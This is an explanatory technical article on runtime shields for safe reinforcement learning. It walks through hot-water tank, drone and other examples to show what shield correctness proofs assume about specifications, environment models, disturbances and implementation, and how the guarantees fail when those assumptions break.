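# What formal shield guarantees assume about models, abstractions and specifications

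## What a shield is and what its proof claims

In reinforcement learning and robotics, a shield is a runtime component that checks each action an automated agent is about to take, and blocks or replaces any that could lead the agent to break a stated safety rule. Engineers compute the shield beforehand from the rule, written in a formal language, and a simplified model of how the surroundings can respond. The computation also yields a proof that, with the shield in place, the agent never breaks the rule, or breaks it with no more than a chosen probability. The idea comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted it to agents that learn in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017).

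Shields are attractive because nobody has to understand how the agent makes its choices, which is often hopeless for a large neural network. But the proof is about a model, so its result holds for a real tank, drone or robot only if the model matches the world in the respects the proof relies on.

### Agents, rules and formulas

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-maker, the agent, by trial and error. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, describes the basic loop. The agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation of its current state and a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many rounds the agent learns a policy, which assigns an action (or a probability for each action) to every state and is meant to maximize the expected total reward.

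The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the present state and the action. In the running example of Könighofer and colleagues, a delivery drone moves over a grid of cells in a southwest wind. If it heads north from cell 4A, it reaches 4B with probability p, and with probability 1 − p the wind carries it into 5B, where there is a building.

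The safety specification formally states which behaviours the agent must avoid, such as hitting the building. The MDP does not include this information. Shields mostly enforce safety properties, which *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) defines as properties for which every violating history has a finite "bad prefix", an opening stretch after which no continuation can satisfy the property. "The drone never hits a building" is a safety property because it is permanently violated at the moment of impact. "The drone arrives within thirty minutes" is one too. "The drone arrives eventually" is not, because at any given moment the drone might still arrive, so a shield would have no obvious point at which to step in.

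Specifications usually take the form of formulas in linear temporal logic, which adds words about time to ordinary "and", "or" and "if". Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate it with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and users draw off between 0 and 1. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and to spare the valve, each new setting has to last at least three seconds. One part of their formula is:

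G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

G means "at every step from now on", X means "at the next step", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". This part of the formula means that at every step, if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for the two steps after that. With one step per second, the valve stays closed for the three seconds. Other parts of the formula keep the level above 0 and below 100 and apply the same delay to opening.

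A labelling function and an environment abstraction connect the formula to the tank. The labelling function maps real states to the facts the shield takes as input, so a level of 99.4 litres becomes the label "level above 99". The environment abstraction is a simplified model of how the tank can respond, here little more than the ranges for inflow and outflow. Given these ranges, the shield has to intervene early, because opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow at up to 2 litres a second, which can add six litres if nobody is drawing water. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues therefore blocks opening the valve above 93 litres. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can still keep the rule, whatever the modelled environment does, and the shield permits only actions that stay inside it.

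### Where the shield sits

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. In the first case, the shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions at each step, and the agent picks from the list. In the second, the agent chooses freely, and the shield replaces the action only if it is unsafe. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts the possible replacements into three types: a random action from the safe set, the safe action closest to the agent's choice, and the output of a separate failsafe controller.

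The placement hardly matters for the proof. Macák and colleagues (2026) show in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* how to convert a shield that replaces actions into one that lists allowed actions. The list contains every action that the replacing shield would leave unchanged. The placement does affect engineering and learning. A shield that lists actions is easy to use with learning algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions as an extra input. A shield that replaces actions also works on a trained agent that won't be retrained, but during training it can obscure which action led to a reward, because the agent proposed one action and the environment responded to another. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two remedies, penalizing the rejected action or assigning it the reward of its substitute. With either remedy, the trained agent may still propose unsafe actions,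 so the shield has to stay on after training.

Heck and colleagues define a shield as a function from the history so far and the agent's choice to a possibly different choice, without reference to the agent's inner workings. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, see this as the main promise of the design, since engineers can retrain or swap the agent without redoing the safety argument. They also show that this does not hold for one common kind of gate, which runs a statistical test on each proposed action separately. Suppose the test wrongly admits an unsafe action 5% of the time, and the agent may try again after a rejection. If all the proposals are unsafe and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is 40% after ten tries and 92% after fifty. The gate therefore has to certify the whole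 set of actions it would admit.

Many designs also include a fallback controller, a simple behaviour such as braking or landing that takes over when the shield or a monitor intervenes. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the classic form of this pattern, which is older than shielding. It combines an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines. A fallback works only if the system still has enough room to carry it out. In *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026), the fallback for a four-legged robot is to slow to a standstill, and the filter checks at each step whether that stop would still be free of collisions. It tests 120 laser-scanned obstacle points at 20 future moments, 2,400 conditions in all.

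Könighofer and colleagues distinguish absolute guarantees from probabilistic ones. An absolute shield guards against every possibility in the model, however unlikely. A drone flying near erratic aircraft may have no action that is safe in every modelled case, so designers settle for a probabilistic shield, which blocks an action if the risk of a violation within some number of steps exceeds a threshold. Both kinds need a fallback for states outside the winning region. With an absolute shield, the agent can reach such a state only if an assumption has failed.

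The main alternative to a shield is a penalty-trained policy, which learns to avoid unsafe actions through negative reward or a limit on expected cost, and runs without anything to block the unsafe actions it still chooses. This training makes violations rarer on average but, as Cinun and Hu point out, does not ensure that each executed action is safe. Assurance for these policies comes from testing. The most rigorous tests produce a statistical certificate, which is a bound on the probability of failure, derived from samples and valid at a stated confidence if the sampling assumptions hold.

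### From the model to the machine

"The tank never overflows" can be a statement about the abstraction or about the tank in the basement. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, a survey of 104 papers on controlled physical systems, call the first an abstract guarantee and the second an operational guarantee. They link the two in one line:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

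The sign ⊨ means "satisfies" and ⇒ means "implies". The letters stand for the following, with the tank as illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the tank |
|---|---|---|
| m | the model | the abstraction with its flow ranges |
| x | offline artefacts used in the design, such as data or trained networks | the measurements behind those ranges |
| w | the real system | the installed tank, valve and gauge |
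| e | the conditions it meets in operation | today's water pressure and demand |
| u | all four together, (w, e, m, x) | this tank, today, paired with this model |
| Ĝ | the abstract guarantee | no modelled run overflows |
| A | the assumptions | the real flows stay within the ranges, and so on |
| G | the operational guarantee | the real tank does not overflow |

If the model and its artefacts satisfy the abstract guarantee, and the assumptions hold for this pairing of model and reality, then the real system satisfies the operational guarantee.

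The two conditions on the left have to be checked differently. Computation on the model can establish Ĝ once and for all. Condition A also depends on w and e, so checking it requires observing the tank itself, either by measuring before deployment or by using a model monitor during operation. A model monitor is a runtime test that raises an alarm when observations disagree with the abstraction.

The implication also holds in only one direction. Li and colleagues' formula requires only that the assumptions together be sufficient for the guarantee, although they describe an assumption as a necessary condition. A tank with a faulty valve may go for years without overflowing. If A is false, the proof gives no reason to expect an overflow or to rule one out.

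The original construction has the same condition. Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shield by solving a game between the agent and its environment, and any play in which the environment does something outside the abstraction counts as a win for the agent. This is deliberate, since the shield only has to work in environments that match the model. An event nobody modelled therefore counts as a success in the proof, whatever happens to the tank. Könighofer and Bloem, who co-wrote the original paper, say with their colleagues in the 2025 overview that "the shield's correctness depends on the model being correct".

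### What has to be true

The assumptions fall into three groups that concern the content of the proof, plus a fourth that concerns the machinery running it.

**Specification.** The formula has to capture what people want. The tank formula constrains only water levels and valve timing, so a shield can enforce it perfectly while the heater makes the water hot enough to scald someone. Designers sometimes knowingly accept a gap like this. Krasowski and colleagues note that the rule is often weakened to "legal" or "passive" safety, under which an unavoidable collision caused by someone else does not count against the agent. Li and colleagues sort the assumptions in their survey under fourteen tags, but none covers the assumption that the specification is right. Their formula takes G as given and does not address whether G is the right requirement.

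The **abstraction** assumption is that the model includes everything the real system can do that bears on the rule. Krasowski and colleagues call such a model conformant. It may also include behaviour the real system cannot produce, though this can make the shield more restrictive. If a plumber connects a second inlet pipe to the tank, the model is no longer conformant, and the shield goes on permitting actions based on the outdated model. The assumption also covers the labelling function. If the gauge sticks at 60 litres while the water stands at 98, the shield will allow the valve to open. Könighofer and colleagues similarly note that a shield can keep the agent out of any state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a camera-based vision system has classified the object ahead correctly.

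**Disturbances.** The disturbance model states the bounds or distributions that a proof assumes for forces, noise and other agents' behaviour. For the tank, the proof assumes an inflow of at most 2 litres a second. If a surge in the mains raises the inflow to 3, the shield still permits opening at 93 litres, nine more litres enter in three seconds, and the tank reaches 102. The line between this group and the previous one is partly a matter of convention, because a high enough bound on inflow would also have covered the plumber's second pipe. But each time the bound is widened, the shield blocks more actions that would be harmless under normal conditions.

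**Implementation.** The running code, its timing and its actuators must behave as the proof describes. For a vehicle approaching a wall, de Niz (2020), in *Scalable Assurance of Cyber-Physical Systems*, separates three requirements: the software computes the correct action (full braking), it does so at the right time (say, 100 milliseconds after the sensor crosses the threshold), and the action has the correct physical effect (the vehicle stops before the wall). Timing is easy to overlook because many proofs treat time as continuous, while computers act in steps. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that such guarantees do not automatically carry over to sampled or delayed execution. Cinun and Hu therefore limit their theorem to the continuous model and to the chosen future moments at which the filter checks the stopping manoeuvre.

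A robot can violate a safety constraint that its commands satisfy if its actuators don't follow those commands exactly. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, built a filter to keep the tool of a remotely operated robot at least 50 millimetres from the switch next to its target. The commanded gap never fell below 50.00 millimetres, but the measured gap fell to 49.04, possibly because the arm lagged behind its commands. The shortfall of about a millimetre did no harm there.

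The shield must also be the only route to the actuators, which Wan and colleagues state as a formal "no bypass" assumption. In the basement, a hand-operated tap that fills the tank by bypassing the controlled valve would violate this assumption.

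## Worst-case proofs over a finite model of the environment

The earliest shields needed no model of the environment. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) designed them for digital circuits, such as a controller for the traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway. The rules concern the controller's output: never show green to both roads, show red to both if an emergency vehicle approaches, and show red to both before the green switches from one road to the other. If the controller breaks a rule, the shield overwrites its output in the same step.

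A shield for a water tank can set the valve but can't set the water level directly. The level then changes over the next few seconds, so the shield needs a model of how the level can respond. Alshiekh and colleagues added the environment abstraction to provide this model. They call the need for an abstraction the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable when the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment.

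### Two automata and a game

The construction starts from two automata, which are finite sets of states with rules for moving between them. Both process the tank's history one step at a time, where each step is a reading and an action, and each rejects the history if it reaches its error state.

The specification automaton tracks whether the agent has kept the rule. For the tank it has six states besides the error state, because it only has to record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been that way for one second, two, or at least three. Closing the valve one second after opening it leads to the error state, as does a level below 1 litre or above 99.

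The abstraction automaton tracks whether the tank has behaved as modelled. It has 100 states, one for each litre of water, plus an error state. In each second, the level may stay the same or rise by one or two litres while the valve is open, and may stay the same or fall by one litre while it is closed. Any other change leads to the error state. The construction assumes that the automaton never rejects a history that the environment can produce, as the definition of an abstraction requires.

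Running the two automata side by side yields a game between the agent and the environment. Each game state pairs a valve state with a water level, which makes 600 pairs, and two special states bring the total to the 602 that Alshiekh and colleagues report. At each step the environment picks a reading and the agent picks an action. The agent wins if the game stays forever inside this set of safe states:

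F^g = (F × Q_M) ∪ (Q × (Q_M \ F_M))

Q is the set of states of the specification automaton, and F is the set of its non-error states. Q_M and F_M are the same sets for the abstraction automaton. The part before the ∪ ("or") contains the game states in which the agent has kept the rule. The part after it contains the game states in which the abstraction automaton has reached its error state, whether or not the agent has kept the rule.

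### Working backwards from failure

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes an algorithm that finds the winning region by working backwards from a list of the states in which the rule is already broken. The algorithm adds every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment has some response that leads to a state on the list. It repeats this step until there is nothing more to add. The states not on the list form the winning region.

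Suppose the level in the tank is between 1 and 2 litres and the valve has been closed for two seconds. Opening the valve now breaks the three-second rule, and keeping it closed may take the level below 1 litre. Both actions can fail, so the state goes on the list. The next pass adds the state with 2 to 3 litres and the valve closed for one second, because the valve has to stay closed and the level may drop into the state just listed. At 3 litres with the valve open for three seconds or more, the agent can safely leave the valve open. This state therefore stays in the winning region, but the shield forbids closing the valve there.

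The same reasoning at the top of the tank gives the 93-litre limit on opening the valve, because the level can reach at most 99 litres from 93 but could reach 100 from 94.

The last step is to read off the allowed actions:

λ(g, l) = {a ∈ A | δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

Here g is the current game state, l the latest reading, A the set of all actions, δ(g, l, a) the game state that follows, and W the winning region. The shield allows exactly the actions that keep the game inside W. A shield that replaces actions applies the same test to the action the agent chooses.

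Alshiekh and colleagues computed all this for the tank in less than a second. Solving a game takes time proportional to its size, but the game can become enormous. Alechina and Logan note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, a set of university lecture slides, that the specification automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and that this is multiplied by the number of states in the abstraction. Designers therefore have good reason to keep the abstraction small by leaving out everything that seems irrelevant to safety.

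### The two theorems

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the resulting shield is correct and that it interferes as little as possible.

The correctness theorem covers every history that the environment, the shield and the agent can produce together. None of these histories breaks the rule, and the shield always has at least one action to allow. The proof follows the game step by step:

1. The game starts in the winning region. (If it doesn't, there is no shield to build.)
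2. From any state in the region, and for any reading, at least one action leads to another state in the region. Otherwise the backward computation would have removed the state.
3. The shield allows only such actions, so the game never leaves the region.
4. Every state in the region belongs to F^g, so at each step either the rule is intact or the abstraction automaton has reached its error state.
5. An environment that conforms to the abstraction never causes that error, so the rule is intact.

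Under the minimal-interference theorem, the shield blocks an action only if it has to. To prove this, Alshiekh and colleagues take a blocked action and construct an imaginary environment in which every response that the abstraction permits has a positive probability. The shield blocked the action because the modelled environment could afterwards force a violation. Violating a safety property takes only finitely many steps, so the violation has a positive probability in the imaginary environment, whatever the agent does next. Any shield that is correct for every environment matching the abstraction must therefore block the action too.

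"Minimal" is also relative to the abstraction. If the inflow to the real tank never exceeds 1.5 litres a second, opening the valve at 94 litres is harmless, because the level reaches at most 98.5 litres. The shield still blocks it because the abstraction allows an inflow of 2 litres a second.

More recent theorems have the same form. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves soundness for models in which an adversary can vary the transition probabilities, but the result again holds relative to a finite safety abstraction.

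Experiments with these shields mostly confirm the theorems in settings where step 5 holds by design. In the two grid worlds of Alshiekh and colleagues, a robot had to avoid walls and, in the larger one, a moving opponent. They computed the shields from what they call a precise abstraction, and only the unshielded robots incurred penalties for unsafe moves. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) goes further by generating the model automatically from the simulated environment with a single command. This removes a source of human error and ensures that the model and the simulation agree from the start. A run without violations is then good evidence that the software is correct, but it doesn't show how well anyone could model a real tank.

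### The paradise state

The correctness proof depends on the second part of F^g. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all game states in which the abstraction automaton has reached its error state into a single "paradise state", from which the agent always wins. Such a clause is hard to avoid, because if impossible readings counted as losses, the environment could win every game by producing one, and no tank would have a shield. Still, Alechina and Logan call the clause a "debatable choice" on their slide.

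The formula for λ determines what happens when such a reading occurs in operation. In the earlier surge example, the inflow rises to 3 litres a second just as the agent opens the valve at 93 litres, with nobody drawing water. One second later the gauge reads 96, although the abstraction permits 95 at most. Any action the agent picks now moves the game to the paradise state, which belongs to W, so every action passes the test. The game never leaves that state, so every action also passes at every later step. A shield that lists allowed actions now lists all of them, and a shield that replaces actions no longer replaces any.

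If the agent leaves the valve open, the tank overflows within the next two seconds. A single second of unusual inflow also disables the shield as printed until someone restarts it. Even after the water pressure returns to normal, the shield will let the agent open the valve at 98 litres or close it at 2.

This behaviour follows from the minimal-interference theorem. The proof justifies each blocked action by describing an environment that fits both the abstraction and the history so far. After an impossible reading, no such environment exists, so the proof can't justify blocking anything. The correctness proof in the conference version of the paper by Alshiekh and colleagues includes this limit, with the shield modifying dangerous actions whenever the abstraction accepts the history up to that point.

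The 2015 shield for circuits, by contrast, keeps enforcing its rules even if the circuit makes a second error while the shield is still recovering from the first. It normally keeps its corrections as small and brief as possible, but after such a second error it enters a fail-safe mode in which it no longer limits its interference. It can keep enforcing the rules because they concern only signals that the shield itself sets.

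The agent may also be badly prepared to stay safe if the shield stops blocking unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues note that an agent given the reward of the substituted action never has to learn to avoid unsafe ones. Pranger and Könighofer count it as a benefit that a shielded agent can concentrate on its task instead of discovering by trial and error how to evade an adversary. This helps while the shield works, but it leaves the agent with little practice at staying safe without the shield.

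### What designers add

A reading that is impossible in the model proves that the abstraction is wrong, so the same automaton could raise an alarm. The alarm's usefulness depends on the failure. With an inflow of 3 litres a second, it comes more than a second before the tank overflows. With an inflow of 7 litres a second, the level reaches 100 litres within the first second, and the alarm and the overflow coincide. A gauge stuck at 60 litres never triggers the alarm, because the model always allows a constant reading. Users may be drawing water as fast as it flows in, or the valve may be closed while nobody uses any. Purpose-built model monitors are designed to catch more of these cases.

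The system also needs a response to the alarm. The usual fallback covers states outside the winning region, but in the 2017 construction the paradise state lies inside it. A fallback triggered only by leaving the region would never start, so the designer also has to trigger it when the abstraction automaton reaches its error state.

Choosing the fallback takes some thought even for the tank. At the impossible reading, the level is 96 litres and the valve has been open for one second. Closing it breaks the three-second rule. Leaving it open for two more seconds could bring the level to 100 even if the inflow dropped back to 2 litres a second. Either action puts one part of the formula at risk, and no part has priority because they are all joined with "and". Most people would presumably accept some wear on the valve to keep the basement dry, but the designer has to make that choice separately.

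The difficulty is common in reactive synthesis, which derives controllers automatically from logical specifications. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) describe the usual goal as satisfying a formula of the form "assumptions → guarantees", which is true whenever the assumptions are false. They imagine a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. When the 101st plane arrives, the assumption is false, so the system satisfies its formula even if it stops serving planes altogether, although it could have served them all a little more slowly. Bloem and Ehlers later co-wrote the 2017 shielding paper.

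They also point out that a controller can satisfy the formula by making its own assumptions false. Their analogy is a football coach who promises a win provided that no player gets injured, and then injures one. A shield can have a similar gap if the modeller overlooks an action. Suppose the abstraction automaton has no transition for opening the valve at 98 litres, because nobody expected anyone to try. Opening it there leads to the automaton's error state, and hence to the paradise state, so the shield allows it. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) studies a class of assumptions that no strategy of the controller can falsify, which rules out failures the controller causes this way.

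Several methods make controllers less brittle. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues survey the following:

- **Weaker assumptions.** An algorithm relaxes the assumptions as far as it can while the guarantees remain achievable.
- **k-resilience.** The controller keeps its guarantees through up to k violations of the assumptions, as long as it then gets enough quiet time to recover.
- **Recovery transitions.** Designers add responses to some violations after the fact, where these don't endanger the guarantees later on.
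- **Robust synthesis.** The controller may break its guarantees after a violation, but only in proportion to how badly the environment broke the assumptions.

The first three enlarge the set of environments that the controller can handle, but don't help with environments outside it. Robust synthesis addresses that case, but it needs a measure of how bad each violation is. For safety rules, a natural measure is the number of time steps in which the rule is broken. That would be a poor measure for the tank, where breaking the rule for a single step can flood the basement.

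*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the example of a mine pump that must run when the water is high and stop when there is methane. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the shield's behaviour is undefined. The paper proposes repairing the specification during operation.

### Making the model more cautious

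Designers can also make impossible readings rarer by letting the abstraction permit more behaviours. The proof then depends on a weaker assumption, which is safer to rely on. If the tank's designer had allowed for an inflow of 3 litres a second, the model would have covered the surge.

The drawback is that the environment has more moves in the game, so the agent has fewer ways to win. An open valve stays open for at least three seconds, and the highest permitted level is 99 litres. If B is the assumed maximum inflow in litres per second, the shield has to forbid opening the valve when the level is above 99 − 3B litres. The table lists this threshold, in whole litres, for several values of B.

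| Assumed maximum inflow (litres per second) | Highest level at which the agent may open the valve |
|---|---|
| 2 | 93 |
| 3 | 90 |
| 10 | 69 |
| 32 | 3 |
| 33 | none |

At rates up to 32 litres a second, the agent has less freedom but can still keep the rule. At 33 it can't, because opening the valve when the tank holds even 1 litre could bring the level to 100, and never opening it could let the tank run dry. The winning region is then empty apart from the paradise state, so the designer gets no shield.

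An abstraction that accepted every possible history would make the assumption trivially true, but it would be useless because the environment could fill or drain the tank in a single step. The designer has to choose a bound that is loose enough to be true and tight enough to be useful, and this choice depends on facts about water mains that aren't in the synthesis algorithm's input.

Algorithms can help with part of the choice. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) take a specification that no controller can satisfy, often because its assumptions about the environment are incomplete, and compute the weakest additional assumption that makes it satisfiable. One step of their method removes a minimal set of the environment's moves from the game between controller and environment. For a tank with a bound of 33, an algorithm of this kind could tell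 the designer which inflows to exclude. But it would select those inflows because excluding them makes the proof possible, so someone still has to check whether the real mains can produce them.

If they can, the remaining option is to lower the safety requirements where possible, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests. Dropping the tank's three-second rule would help a great deal, because the agent could then close the valve after one second and would have room to operate even with an inflow of 33 litres a second. If no requirement can be dropped, designers can limit the probability of a violation instead of ruling violations out entirely. The model must then include how likely each outcome is, as well as which outcomes are possible.

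## Proofs over probabilistic and learned models

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses sensor and actuator failures, which are rare but can be catastrophic, to motivate probabilistic models such as Markov decision processes (MDPs). A model that omits these failures is too optimistic, while a worst-case game that allows them at any moment is too pessimistic to yield a useful shield.

Over an unlimited run, any event with a fixed nonzero chance at each step will eventually happen. Designers therefore often count only violations within the next h steps, where h might be the length of the mission or the life of the battery.

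### The h-step threshold

Let x(s, h) be the lowest probability of reaching a bad state from state s within h steps that any behaviour of the agent can achieve. It is 1 if s is bad. For every other state it is 0 when h = 0, and otherwise

x(s, h) = min_a Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′, h − 1)

Here P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The sum is the risk of taking a now and acting as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows a if this risk is at most a threshold ε. Computing all the values takes time proportional to the number of states, actions and steps.

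In the drone example, heading north from cell 4A ends in a building if the wind interferes. If the wind interferes 5% of the time and the route onward from 4B is risk-free, heading north carries a 5% risk. If the drone has no better move at 4A, heading east from 3A to 4A carries a risk of 0.95 × 5%, or 4.75%. A shield with a 5% threshold allows both moves, and one with a 3% threshold blocks both.

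The overview also demonstrates shielding on a larger grid, with a horizon of 20 steps. Shields with thresholds of 3% and 5% let the drone fly between two buildings, while a threshold of zero forced it to go around. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes, but drones with nonzero thresholds learned faster and earned more reward than those with a zero threshold or no shield.

### What the threshold leaves open

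The recursion assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible after the current action, but nothing makes it do so. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with an agent that repeatedly chooses between a safe action A and a risky action B. The probability of reaching a bad state within four steps must not exceed 10%. At each step, taking B now and A from then on would keep the risk within this limit, so the shield allows B every time.

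Suppose each use of B leads to a bad state with probability 6%. One use stays within the limit. Two uses give a total risk of 1 − 0.94², or 11.6%, and four give 21.9%. The shield guarantees only that the agent always has some way to keep the remaining risk within the limit.

The overview accepts this drawback because a shield that remembered earlier uses of B would be harder to compute and would restrict the agent for risks it had already survived. The second reason has some merit, since a drone that has crossed a windy gap is in no more danger than one that went around it. But an operator who sets a limit of 10% per mission presumably cares how many missions end in a crash, and with four uses of B, more than one in five do.

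The method has had this problem from the start. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) used a relative threshold, so the shield blocks an action if it is riskier than the safest available action by more than a chosen factor. They acknowledged that a sequence of bad choices could still break the rule with high probability. They also warned that model errors accumulate over longer horizons, which was one reason to keep the horizon short.

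A shield with a short horizon can detect danger too late to avoid it. In the Pac-Man experiments, the shield used a horizon of ten steps. With one ghost in a small maze, it raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With four ghosts in the largest maze, the agent won no games with or without the shield. The ghosts could surround Pac-Man over more than ten steps, and by the time the danger came within the horizon, there was no way out.

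Heck and colleagues measured how far the total risk can exceed the limit. In one power-management problem with a limit of 1%, an agent trained only for reward reached a bad state with probability 47.9%. A threshold shield made no difference because it allowed every action the agent chose.

### Carrying a budget through the run

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by extending the state with a violation budget, the probability of a violation that the agent may still incur.

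In the example above, the agent starts with a budget of 10%. If it takes B, it reaches a bad state in 6% of cases, and each of these counts as a full violation. The new budget y for the other 94% has to satisfy

0.06 × 1 + 0.94 × y ≤ 0.10

so y is at most 4.26%. A second use of B would need 6%, and the shield blocks it. If the agent takes A instead, it keeps the full 10%. It can also randomize. After one use of B, it may take B again with a probability of up to 70.9%, which brings the total risk to exactly 10%.

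In general, the agent assigns a budget v(s′) to each possible next state, subject to two conditions:

Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · v(s′) ≤ y and v(s′) ≥ β(s′)

Here y is the current budget, and β(s′) is the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching a bad state from s′. In a bad state, β is 1.

The safety theorem follows from these conditions. The budget starts at the limit p, its expected value never rises, and it equals 1 once a run reaches a bad state, so the probability of reaching one can't exceed p. This holds for runs of any length, so the shield doesn't need a horizon. But it does need a policy that keeps the risk within the limit forever, and no such policy exists if every step carries an unavoidable hazard.

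The computed β also must not be too low. Value iteration, the standard algorithm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early would understate the risk. The researchers therefore use variants that yield an upper bound.

Absolute shields are both correct and minimally interfering. Heck and colleagues prove that shields with a limit strictly between 0 and 1 can't always be both. In their counterexample, the agent is equally likely to enter either of two states, which can be pictured as rooms that each have a safe exit and a fatal one. With a limit of 50%, an agent that would take the fatal exit only in the left room complies, and so does an agent that would take it only in the right room. An agent that would take the fatal exit in both rooms always fails.

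An agent that chooses the fatal exit in the left room could be following either a safe plan or the plan that always fails. Blocking the exit therefore interferes with a safe agent. If the shield allows it instead, it has to block the fatal exit on the right, which interferes with the other safe agent.

Violation budgets seem to avoid this conflict because the agent has to provide more information. Before it knows which room it will enter, it has to divide its budget between the two, for example 100% for the left room and 0% for the right. The disadvantage is that the agent has to be designed to make these divisions, whereas an ordinary shield works with any agent.

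Heck and colleagues also construct shields that don't require this. Their shield initially allows only the safest actions, then adds choices from past episodes, each time checking that the total risk stays within the limit. In the power-management problem, the shield kept the risk at 1.0%. In a drone task with a limit of 20%, it allowed 54% of the agent's actions, compared with 21% for a shield that tolerates no risk.

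The shield may add choices only between episodes. If it updated during an episode, it would allow the fatal exit in whichever room the agent entered, and the agent would always fail.

### From samples to a guarantee

These proofs all assume the model's probabilities are correct. In practice someone has to estimate them, and an estimate from limited data can be too low. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, replaces each estimate with a range.

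For each state and action, the researchers draw N samples and count how many lead to a given next state. If the count is k, the Clopper-Pearson interval for the true probability runs from L to U:

L = Beta⁻¹(τ/2; k, N − k + 1)

U = Beta⁻¹(1 − τ/2; k + 1, N − k)

Beta⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution. L is 0 if k = 0, and U is 1 if k = N. The interval excludes a probability only if that probability would make a count at least as extreme as k very unlikely. It contains the true value with probability at least 1 − τ. Here each transition gets its own interval, but the same kind of interval can also bound the failure rate of a whole policy.

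Suppose B fails in 6 of 100 trials. With τ = 5%, the interval runs from 2.2% to 12.6%. The shield has to use the upper end, which is over the 10% limit, so the agent can't freely choose B even once. If B fails in 60 of 1,000 trials, the interval runs from 4.6% to 7.7%, and the shield can allow B once. A shield based on the point estimate would treat both cases as a 6% risk.

An MDP with a set of possible distributions for each state and action is called a robust MDP. The researchers treat it as a game in which the agent chooses an action and an adversary then chooses the probabilities from the set. For a state that isn't bad, β becomes

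β(s) = min_a max_μ Σ_s′ μ(s′) · β(s′)

where μ ranges over the distributions in the set for s and a. The condition on budgets uses the same maximum, so the budget has to suffice under the worst probabilities in the set. By the soundness theorem, if the true probabilities lie in these sets, every policy that complies with the shield keeps the true probability of a violation at or below p.

If the model has ψ possible transitions, the probability that at least one interval misses its true value is at most ψτ. All the intervals are therefore correct with probability at least 1 − ψτ, and the safety guarantee holds with the same confidence.

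For a large model, τ has to be tiny. One abstraction in the experiments has 2,222 states and two actions, so it has up to 9.9 million transitions, and an overall confidence of 95% requires a τ of about 5 in a billion. But the required number of samples grows only with the logarithm of 1/τ. If an outcome never occurs in 1,000 samples, the upper limit on its probability is 0.37% with τ = 5% and about 2.0% with τ at 5 in a billion.

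The guarantee involves two probabilities, with p limiting the chance of a violation during a run and the 5% limiting the chance that the data were misleading. If the data were misleading, the theorem gives no bound for any run with that shield. With p = 1%, the total probability of a violation, judged before the data are collected, could therefore be almost 6%. In the 2,222-state model, raising the confidence to 99.999% while keeping the same upper limit on unseen outcomes would take about 43% more samples, so there is little reason to settle for 95% if samples are easy to collect.

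The paper also bounds how much reward an agent can lose by using the shield. These bounds need further assumptions, and one constant in them can grow exponentially with the size of the model. The safety theorem doesn't depend on them.

### Outcomes that never appear in the samples

The upper limit on the probability of an unseen outcome never reaches zero, however many samples the researchers draw. With τ = 5%, it is still 0.018% after 20,000 samples. This can make a proof about runs of any length impossible. If the adversary may assign even that small a probability to a bad state at every step, the run is certain to reach that state eventually, and no shield can keep the probability of reaching it within the required limit.

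The researchers consider two ways to rule out unseen transitions. One is to assume that the graph of the MDP is known, meaning that someone specifies in advance which transitions are possible. The samples are then used only to estimate how likely each transition is. This brings back the main assumption of the worst-case proofs, that the abstraction includes everything that can happen.

The other is to assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability p_min. The algorithm adds up the lower limits for the outcomes it has observed after an action. If the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, it rules out any other outcome, whose probability would have to be below p_min. For an action with only one observed outcome, a p_min of 1% and τ = 5%, this takes 368 samples.

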